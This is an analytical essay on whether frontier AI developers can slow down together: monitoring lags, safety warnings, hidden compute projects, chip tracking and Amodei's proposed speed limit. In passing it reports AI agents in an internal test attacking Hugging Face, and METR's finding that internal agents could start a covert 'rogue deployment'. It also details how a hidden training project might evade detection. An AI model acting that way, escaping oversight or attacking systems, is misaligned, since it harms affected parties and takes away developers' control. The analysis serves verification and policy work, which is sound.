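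The limit depends heavily on the danger. The table shows the same calculation for other hazards and converts the lags to years, assuming one unit of time is ten years.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives | If one unit is ten years |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | pacing fails at any lag | – |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 11 months |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 2 years |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 3.5 years |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 6 years |
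| 1.0 or more | pacing survives any lag | – |

On this scale, a lag of a few months would matter only if the danger were barely high enough to justify pacing at all. But the scale allows long lags because it assumes slow growth. It implies that a firm racing against a rival that stands still would increase its profit by only about 22% a year, while Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in a single quarter of 2026. If one unit is one year instead, the limit on the lag is about seven months at a hazard of 0.9 and about one month at 0.6. The model shows the direction of a lag's effect, but not how many months are too many.

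This extension also leaves out the danger from hidden models. It assumes that capability creates risk only when a firm deploys it to the public. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an internal test. If hidden models are dangerous, a firm that races in secret puts its own future profits at risk sooner, which should make cheating less attractive, but its rivals and the public can't see that danger growing.

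### When a rival might never stop

Even a developer that learns quickly what its rivals are doing may not trust them to respond sensibly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what such an agreement would need.

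In this model, each firm develops at full speed until it stops for good, and the danger ends only when both have stopped. When one firm stops, its rival finds out after a random delay. In the main example, each firm gets 1.18 if both race forever and 10 if both stop immediately, so both would much rather stop together. A firm that stops while its rival never does gets only 0.74.

If each firm knows that the other is rational, even poor monitoring prevents an endless race. In this example, racing forever is sustainable only if the average monitoring delay is longer than 15 units of time. That is close to having no monitoring at all, because the hazard is so high that a disaster would come after one unit on average. With faster monitoring, both firms eventually stop. Each would still prefer the other to stop first, which wastes some time, but the expected waste shrinks roughly in proportion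 to the delay.

Doubt about the rival does more damage. Suppose a firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops, whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy", but a perfectly sane developer that thinks the danger is small would behave in the same way. With an average delay of two units, the outcome depends on the probability that the rival is rational:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What happens |
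|---|---|
| below 9% | both firms race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | rational firms may stop together, or both may race forever |
| above 17% | an endless race between two rational firms becomes less likely, with at most a 4% chance when the probability is 50% |

Faster monitoring can make restraint harder before it makes it easier. Suppose each firm gives its rival an 8% chance of being rational. If news takes more than 2.3 units to arrive on average, rational firms can still agree to stop on the same day, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be too dangerous. If the delay is between 0.56 and 2.3 units, waiting is safe enough to be tempting, so each firm waits for the other and neither stops. Below 0.56 units, a firm can safely stop first because a rational rival will see this and quickly follow.

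This reversal is a reason to be wary of half-measures, but it needs unusual conditions. With these numbers, it happens only when firms put the chance of a rational rival between about 7% and 12%. Firms that put the chance higher benefit from any increase in speed. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that stopping is permanent, but a developer that pauses training can start again the next day, so its rivals would have to keep watching.

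### When a warning helps a rival

Sometimes a developer has good reason to make its progress public. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the flaws. From the announcement, OpenAI and everyone else also learned that such a model was possible and that Anthropic had it.

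Ding (2026) models this problem in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. A laboratory finds proof of a dangerous capability and can either publish a warning or stay silent. The warning lets defenders reduce the danger and contains no technical secrets. But advanced laboratories are more likely to make such discoveries, so a rival that reads the warning has reason to think the laboratory is ahead. The rival then decides whether to speed up its own research.

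In the numerical example, 70% of the laboratories that find a danger are advanced, and a rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the laboratory issuing a warning is advanced. If laboratories always published, every warning would make rivals speed up, because the chance would be 70%. But advanced laboratories have more to lose if rivals speed up, so they withhold warnings more often, and a published warning becomes weaker evidence that a laboratory is advanced. In equilibrium, a warning implies exactly a 60% chance that the laboratory is advanced, so the rival is indifferent and speeds up only some of the time.

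The next table shows the effect of increasing the reward that someone, such as a government, pays laboratories for warnings. Without any warnings, the probability of an accident is 3.6%.

| Reward for a warning (in the model's units) | Chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up | Change in accident probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| none | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.7 | 38% | −0.039 |
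| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel as well | 8% | −0.159 |

A small reward helps because it leads laboratories to share warnings they would otherwise keep to themselves, but a large one does harm because rivals respond to more of the warnings. Every warning in the model is true, so checking only their accuracy would not reveal this harm.

The confidential channel works much better than any reward. Its reports reach fewer defenders, but an advanced laboratory can use it to report a danger without alerting its rivals. Advanced laboratories send about a third of their reports through it, and the remaining warnings then cause far less racing.

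Ding shows that voluntary warnings make accidents less likely overall if a laboratory gains nothing from warning except a lower risk of an accident. Such a laboratory would warn, despite the burden of doing so and the chance that rivals speed up, only if it expected the warning to do more good than harm. This argument fails if the laboratory also gains publicity, or if rivals' efforts to catch up endanger people whose losses the laboratory doesn't count. OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing". If he was even partly right, Anthropic's willingness to warn is weaker evidence that the warning made the world safer.

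There is little evidence that rivals react in this way. OpenAI expanded its trusted access programme for cybersecurity models soon after Anthropic's announcement, but it had been running the programme since February. Ding points out that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans. OpenAI did report that it began working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Although OpenAI was responding to news of progress rather than a safety warning, this suggests that a developer will move people and chips quickly when it hears that something can be done.

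### How far internal models run ahead of public ones

The monitoring lag matters because developers don't release their models as soon as they have them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, was a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evaluators had access to each company's most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how the company used them.

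METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. This is a further reason to doubt Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that capabilities become dangerous only after release. A rival that judged the danger by public models alone could miss the danger from unreleased ones.

OpenAI's summer of 2026 gives a rough idea of how long the gap can be. Some of the agents in its July cybersecurity test ran on an unreleased model, about eight weeks before the release of GPT-6 Astra. If that model was Astra or an early version of it, the gap was at least eight weeks. With the length of tasks that models can complete doubling every four months, eight weeks of hidden progress would be worth a factor of

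2^(1.84/4) ≈ 1.38

A rival that looked only at released models would underestimate by just over a quarter the length of task OpenAI's models could complete.

But rivals can learn about a model before its release. Anthropic's competitors learned about Mythos Preview from an announcement, when most people couldn't use it. Rivals can also hear about a model through rumours or from researchers who change jobs. The monitoring lag is therefore often shorter than the time to release. It could also be longer, because testing a released model doesn't reveal how much compute its developer is using to train the next one.

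### What developers could safely reveal

Developers that want to pace themselves need to know whether the others are keeping to the same limit. This information helps in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, except in the narrow range where faster monitoring gives firms a reason to wait for proof. The information has to cover internal AI models, since a developer that reports only what it releases could race for months without the others knowing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers commit to revealing internal progress before release, for example through an outside evaluator with access to their work.

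An exact account of every developer's internal progress shows who is ahead and by how much. If two developers learn that they are a few weeks apart, they may cut corners, as Armstrong and colleagues feared. An evaluator could avoid some of this by reporting only whether each developer is below an agreed level of capability. Developers would then not learn their exact order in the race while everyone complied, but they could still respond if one of them exceeded the agreed level.

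A wide lead is safer to reveal than a narrow one, because a follower that knows it can't win has less reason to take risks. But the leader would have to prove its lead. Khrushchev hoped his boast about Soviet missiles would make the Americans give way, but it frightened them into building missiles. A follower may also keep racing if it expects to profit from second place, as several AI developers do.

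New methods are the riskiest thing to reveal, since rivals can learn where to look even from a rumour that one works. Developers can tell defenders in confidence which software to fix, and defenders usually don't need to know how a developer trained the model that found the flaw.

An evaluator can report only on developers that give it access. METR's assessment covered four of the five developers with the most compute, but not xAI or any Chinese developer. It also could not have covered a project that nobody knew about.

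## Whether a large AI project could stay hidden

Pacing could also fail because of a developer that no evaluator is watching, such as a secret government programme, a company that hides its progress, or a newcomer that doesn't exist yet.

### The argument from the unknown rival

People who think a slowdown can't work often argue in four steps:

1. An agreement to slow down binds only the developers that join it.
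2. Someone else, whom they don't know about or who starts later, could keep going.
3. That outsider could overtake them, and it might be less careful.
4. So the known developers shouldn't slow down.

Anthropic made a similar argument about known rivals when it withdrew its promise to pause. The clearest statements about hidden rivals come from people who want an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, warn that if inspectors can't find hidden facilities, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a deal between the United States and China. He writes that once a university's hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, "anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers", and no deal can work without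 trust.

A promise between developers binds only those that make it, but a government agreement that covers the few makers of advanced chips also affects developers that made no such promise, because nobody can train a large model without chips.

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by the end of 2025 it was one of the five developers with the most compute, but its rivals could follow its growth in the news. Members of an agreement to slow down would have time to bring such a newcomer in, or to speed up again if it refused to join.

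The mere possibility of a hidden rival isn't enough to justify racing. Nobody can ever prove that there isn't one, so if it were enough, it would justify racing forever, however dangerous AI became. The choice depends on the chance *h* that a hidden rival is racing and will overtake the others. In the assurance game described earlier, pacing is better if *h* is below one half. But if being overtaken is a disaster worth −10 instead of 0, pacing is worth 3(1 − *h*) − 10*h* and racing 2(1 − *h*) + *h*, so pacing is better only if *h* is below 1/12, or about 8%. People who fear being overtaken that much can reasonably worry about an unlikely rival. How unlikely it is depends mainly on how much compute a project could hide.

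### What a frontier project needs

The leading developers are too large to go unnoticed. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* says that OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle and more land than 450 football pitches. It will cost $32 billion and take a few thousand construction workers about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from late 2025, projects that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100 equivalents, which would draw about 2.5 gigawatts.

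A hidden project could be smaller. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) estimates that training a model with 10^27 operations in two years would take roughly 20,000 H100s, drawing 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 American homes. At $40,000 each, the chips alone would cost $800 million. Parshall's assumptions favor the project, and if the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, it would need about 39,000 of them.

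By comparison, 2.5 million H100 equivalents running for three months at 40% of peak would perform nearly 8 × 10^27 operations. In two years, the hidden project would therefore do about an eighth of what a leader could do in three months. Running for much longer wouldn't help, because a run that started later with better chips and methods would overtake any run longer than about two years. Parshall gets this limit by assuming that an agreement has already slowed AI research. At today's faster pace, the limit would be shorter.

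The final training run is only a small part of the work, so a hidden project would need far more compute than that run uses, unless it could copy its methods from others. It would probably need at least a few hundred researchers and engineers, many of whom would have to disappear from jobs where people knew them. It would also have to pay for everything without income from customers, which mostly limits such projects to governments and very rich companies.

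### How others could notice it

Large data centres are easy to find in satellite images because their cooling equipment is easy to recognise. The table summarises what Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could detect if nobody tried to hide the site.

| Size of site (H100 equivalents) | Power | What satellites can do |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | 10 MW or more | find it reliably |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | see it, but struggle to tell it from other commercial buildings |
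| 100 | 0.1 MW | see nothing distinctive |

The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single analysis, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do much better. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an actively hidden site could hold 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

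Epoch AI had mapped sites with only about 15% of the world's AI chips, but this may understate how much could be found, because it was looking for the largest sites and relied on public sources. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of compute. Even a perfect map wouldn't show who is using each building, because developers sometimes rent in secret. Heat is one sign of activity. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, says they show which parts of a data centre are running.

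Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites than satellites can. With cooling, 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 American homes. They draw it day and night, whereas most businesses use less power at night. In one sample of larger buildings that Parshall examined, only 0.8% had such a steady load. Utilities have found loads of this size before. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used electricity data to find illegal cannabis farms, which drew an estimated 20 to 40 kilowatts each, and cut annual power theft by more than 80%.

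Some deliberately hidden sites wouldn't stand out in electricity records, so inspectors would have to visit possible locations. For a single site with 20,000 H100s, Parshall counts only about fifty industrial sites in the United States that could conceal the load, few enough to inspect them all. For smaller sites, inspectors in many scenarios would need to make around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as US workplace safety inspectors already make. However, the analysis covers only the American grid and leaves out projects that generate their own power. It also relies on electricity records, which a government hiding its own project wouldn't hand over.

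Splitting a project into many small sites makes each one harder to find but gives investigators more chances. If there are *n* sites, and each has an independent chance *d* of discovery, the chance that investigators find at least one is

1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*

Splitting 20,000 H100s into groups of 16 would create 1,250 sites. If investigators had just a 0.24% chance of finding any particular site, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

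The same formula applies to people. If each of 500 employees has a 0.2% chance a year of revealing the project, the chance that at least one does is 63% in the first year and 86% within two. The 0.2% is only an example; the real rate depends on loyalty, fear and how much each person knows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates human intelligence, including spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews, as highly feasible within a year. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare also include monitoring where AI researchers work, since a hidden project has to recruit them from somewhere.

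Sales records help even when nobody can see the site. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Those probably belong to many small buyers, but a single project that had them all would have about as much compute as Anthropic had at the time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that records of other equipment could help too, because data centres use many specialised parts besides chips.

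### What makes hiding easier

Chip smuggling is the best evidence that large numbers of chips can go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100 equivalents (90% confidence interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, in breach of US export controls. That is about a third of China's compute, and about as much as xAI had.

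Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two methods. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each sells. The medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, are reassuringly close, but both depend on guesses. For the first method, Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected about 25% of smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly because 25% is the detection rate for tax evasion.

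Investigators have also worked slowly in the cases so far. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. On December 8, 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of a Chinese executive who they say helped divert Nvidia servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). No court has tested the allegation yet, but if it is true, the chips could have been in use for a year or more before the charges became public.

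Still, chip smuggling doesn't show that a frontier project could stay hidden. Journalists found at least 70 sellers of smuggled chips in China, many of which sold dozens or hundreds at a time. Their customers included an electrical appliance company. A secret project would have to collect a large share of the smuggled chips without attracting attention.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which US export controls generally still allowed in April 2026. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents from American cloud providers. The upper figure is what might be left after American developers take their share, so it is a ceiling and not a likely amount. A developer that rents chips needs no data center of its own for satellites to find, but the cloud provider knows that somebody is using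 the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* therefore recommends that providers check their customers' identities, much as banks do.

Developers can also spread training over several places. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange updates after every step, so they need to be close together. A method called DiLoCo gives each group of chips its own copy of the model, and the groups combine their updates only occasionally. Parshall's simulations suggest that this usually adds little to the total compute needed, but nobody knows how much it would add at frontier scale. The largest successful decentralised run had reached only about 0.1% of that scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

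Chips that people already own are another problem for any agreement. Owners would have to declare them, and investigators would have to find any that went undeclared. After that, the problem should shrink as old chips wear out, as long as new ones are tracked.

Better methods could eventually matter more than any of this. They currently cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. Under an agreement that restricted AI research, Parshall uses a factor of 1.5. A training run that takes 2.5 million H100 equivalents today would fit within the 10,000 at which satellite detection starts to fail after

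log(250) / log(3) ≈ 5 years

at the current pace, and after almost 14 years at the slower one. So an agreement that relies on finding large buildings can work for some years, but it gets weaker as methods improve. Slowing the spread of new methods would make it last longer.

### Tracking chips and checking their use

Because small data centres are hard to find, most proposals start with the chips. The table shows what the main measures can prove.

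| Measure | What it can prove | How ready it was in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | who owns each registered chip and where it should be | sales records cover most chips, but countries share no common register |
| Location check | roughly where a working chip is | Nvidia reportedly calls it feasible; its trade association calls it untested |
| Inspection | which chips are at a site on the day | usable wherever the host country allows it |
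| Workload record | what a registered chip has been computing | one to two years of development still to do |

A registry works only if someone checks it against the actual chips, as Nvidia did when it counted Megaspeed's. Location checks could automate part of this. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out Beijing. A secret key inside the chip proves which chip is replying. The check doesn't show what the chip is doing, but inspectors have a reason to visit if a registered chip stops replying.

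The US Chip Security Act would require a way to check that exported AI chips haven't gone to forbidden destinations. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't comment. By December 8 the House had included the bill in its annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

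The Chip Security Act would be weaker than its name suggests. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the March version gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspection, which might give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrive. Rehman isn't a lawyer, but the wording supports the point. The requirement also covers only chips that go to or move within foreign countries, so it couldn't reveal a secret project inside the United States.

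Inspections and location checks can't show whether a chip is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. An inspector also needs records of what the chips did. For example, the operator might declare a training run and save its intermediate results, and the inspector could then repeat a randomly chosen part and check that the results match. War on the Rocks describes a system in which developers and cloud providers would keep records that show any tampering. A joint office would compare these with the chip register and ask to visit a site if they didn't match. Rodriguez and Cox report that the equipment for verifying Plan A would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

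Seven of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could reliably track new chips and supervise declared ones, if necessary by shutting down factories or data centres. Finding undeclared chips is the weakest part of such a system. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) devotes one group of its 28 mechanisms to covert projects. None of these measures makes a government want to comply, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how two governments that distrust each other would check each other's enforcement.

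### The German bomb and the missile gap

The German bomb project that the Americans feared never got far. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. American investigators had no convincing evidence of how little Germany had achieved until November 1944, when they read German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. By then the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and it carried on. Joseph Rotblat, one of its physicists, left when he learned that Germany had no bomb, but almost nobody else left.

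The Manhattan Project shows that a huge programme can stay hidden from one rival and not from another. The news of Hiroshima astonished German scientists, but the Soviet Union had spies inside Los Alamos. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov also noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that they were working on a bomb. A similar silence would reveal less today, because frontier developers already keep many of their methods secret.

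The missile gap is a closer parallel to the problem of counting data centres. The Soviet Union's few missiles were at fixed sites. An American satellite returned its first photographs in August 1960, covering more Soviet territory in one mission than all the earlier spy flights combined. By late 1961, American estimates no longer showed a gap. Satellites could similarly help count data centres above 10 megawatts. But unlike missiles, data centres have more than one purpose, and one that serves customers looks the same from above as one that trains a dangerous model. Better methods also make data centres three times more powerful each year, which was not true of missiles.

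In both cases, Americans overestimated a rival they couldn't see, which suggests that fear of a hidden project is poor evidence that one exists. But two cases can't establish a rule, and governments have also underestimated rivals. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before the CIA expected, partly because its spies had stolen the design. A hidden AI project could also save years of work by stealing methods or a finished model. A stolen model would be ready to run, whereas the German project would have needed factories on the scale of the Manhattan Project's even with the right design.

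### Catching up before anyone responds

A project with a few thousand chips might escape notice for years and never become dangerous. It can't catch up with leaders who are still advancing with the same methods and far more compute, but it can if they stop or stay below a fixed limit.

If the leaders stopped at the level OpenAI could reach with the 1.7 million H100 equivalents it had at the end of 2025, a hidden project with a fixed stock of chips could close the gap through better methods. The next table shows how long that would take at the two rates used above.

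| Hidden compute (H100 equivalents) | If methods improve threefold a year | If they improve 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.7 years | 12.7 years |
| 100,000 | 2.6 years | 7.0 years |
| 300,000 | 1.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 660,000 (every chip smuggled into China by the end of 2025) | 0.9 years | 2.3 years |

These times are probably too short, because they assume that the hidden project uses all its chips for one purpose and gets every improvement as soon as anyone finds it. But a rule of thumb from Astral Codex Ten gives similar results. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, which would put a project with 100,000 H100 equivalents about 1.2 to 2.5 years behind OpenAI.

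The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. It estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. At the end of 2025, 1.5% of all chips sold was about 300,000 H100 equivalents. At the slower rate in the table, such a project would take 4.3 years to reach the point where OpenAI stopped, and a decisive advantage should take longer. The estimate comes from people who want the deal. Plan A would require developers to publish their research, which a hidden project could read. The plan's defenders reply that most progress would come from adding more chips, which a hidden project couldn't copy as easily.

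Even if a hidden project caught up with the leading developers, it would have to stay ahead once they found out. They would still have their chips and could start training again. If a secret run took two years on 20,000 H100s, OpenAI could in principle repeat it in about nine days with the chips it had at the end of 2025. In practice it would take longer, because the work can't be split perfectly across more chips, and the leaders would also have to serve customers and work out the methods. But if they learned of the project within a few months, they could probably respond before its lead became large.

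That response might come too late if AI was already doing most of the hidden project's research. It would also restart the race, perhaps in more dangerous conditions. So the monitoring lag matters for hidden rivals too.

The possibility of an unknown rival is therefore a weak argument against a slowdown of about a year, unless someone has already secretly gathered several hundred thousand chips. It is a much stronger argument against a ten-year pause that leaves chip sales uncontrolled and lets methods improve at today's pace.

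## Attempts by companies to slow down together

In 2026 the leading developers began to discuss in public whether they could slow down together. In January, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was very simple, and that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped. By November he still opposed a pause, but he wanted Congress to limit how fast AI can improve itself.

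### The petition for a way to slow down

In June, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Quartz reported that its co-founder Jack Clark, speaking to CNN, compared his situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. Anthropic wouldn't stop on its own because it thought this would change who leads without starting the wider debate it wanted. It wanted several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to check that the others had stopped.

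Scientific American noted that skeptics could read such warnings as a business strategy that draws regulators' attention to the frontier while Anthropic keeps racing towards it. Anthropic had raised $65 billion in late May and filed confidentially to go public in the same week as the post. The timing fits this reading, though a company about to sell shares also takes a risk when it warns that its technology may become hard to control.

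On July 28, soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

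One count found 546 signatures from Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google and its DeepMind laboratory (1.9%), with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn. Senior staff signed at a much higher rate, and included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that xAI was conspicuously absent. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, but OpenAI wrote only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

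People with very different views could sign such a modest request. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who also signed opposed stopping. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the statement was too soft. It opens by saying that a better future "is not guaranteed", but Soares says experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, someone would close it immediately. Mowshowitz replies that fewer people would have signed a blunter statement. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many insiders want the means to slow down, but they don't show how many would use those means soon.

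### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, about six weeks after the petition, Amodei proposed that companies actually start slowing down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One was that AI progress had sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building AI. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, which made him fear that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned than OpenAI's, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

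By pacing, Amodei meant that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm it. Companies would go on training models. His plan had three steps:

| Step | What it involves | Whom it bound when he proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | outsiders such as METR get ongoing access much like an employee's, check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models | Anthropic, by its own promise; Amodei wanted governments to require it of the others |
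| Coordination in democracies | frontier companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | nobody; some forms need government support to be legal |
| Global coordination | democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones | nobody; it depends on governments |

The rest of the plan depends most on the evaluators, because they could check whether rivals are keeping their promises, even on unreleased models. But Amodei didn't insist on taking the steps in order.

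Sam Altman replied the same day, saying OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed with Amodei within hours. Their agreement did not commit SpaceX or Google to anything. According to Parekh, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, disagreed.

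Anthropic followed up in October by agreeing to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and embedded evaluators had started work there by the end of November. In September, the White House had also backed similar steps for the whole industry in an accord with the companies.

### Five rules for Congress

In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for a law. Parekh summarises its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

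1. Companies assess the risks every time they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit keeps AI from taking over the whole job of building its successors.
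5. Companies may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The law would also cover models that companies use only internally, such as those behind the attack on Hugging Face.

Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he says obeying the federal law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points, which make the proposal look less like an attempt to replace tough state rules with a weak federal one.

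### How the speed limit would work

Developers have used AI for years to write code that filters data or to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other extreme, an AI system would build its successor, which would build the next one, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this full recursive self-improvement. He thinks AI may soon be capable of it and that no company should do it.

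He proposes a waiting period to separate the two. A developer couldn't use a new model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

If each model has to wait *w* days before it can help to build the next, there can be at most 365/*w* generations a year. That is about six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. The rule limits how often models can improve their successors, but not how large each improvement is. A developer could also try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of them "significant" by itself.

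Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effect of a 60–90 day wait using a model of AI progress that he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project built. He generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. In the median result, the wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He stresses that both figures are very uncertain.

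Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by how short it is. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that AI will get beyond Anthropic's control after six more generations. A 14-day wait for each generation would then add 84 days. He calls this estimate optimistic because there may be fewer than six generations left and it assumes that all progress stops during each wait.

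Researchers could continue with the previous model during a wait, so progress wouldn't stop. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic would lose about 7 days of progress if it did without any AI for 14 days. It would therefore lose at most 42 days over six waits, and probably less. Lifland similarly estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

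The wait would delay research more as AI did more of the work. If people could contribute almost nothing and the older model was much worse, each 14-day wait would delay research by nearly 14 days. So the speed limit has little effect on today's research and the most effect on the fully automated research that Amodei wants to prevent. Even then, a government that wanted a delay of years would need a much longer wait or another kind of limit.

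### What to limit and how to measure it

The waiting period limits one use of a new model. Other proposals limit its capability, or the compute that goes into research:

| Proposal | What it limits | What someone would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | how soon a new model can help to build the next | how much better the model is than the last one, and which models do the research |
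| Amodei's pacing rule | capability that outruns safety | both capability and safety |
| OpenAI's proposal | how capable AI becomes relative to people | how AI and people compare |
| The AI Futures Project's cap | compute used for AI research | the number of chips and what each is doing |

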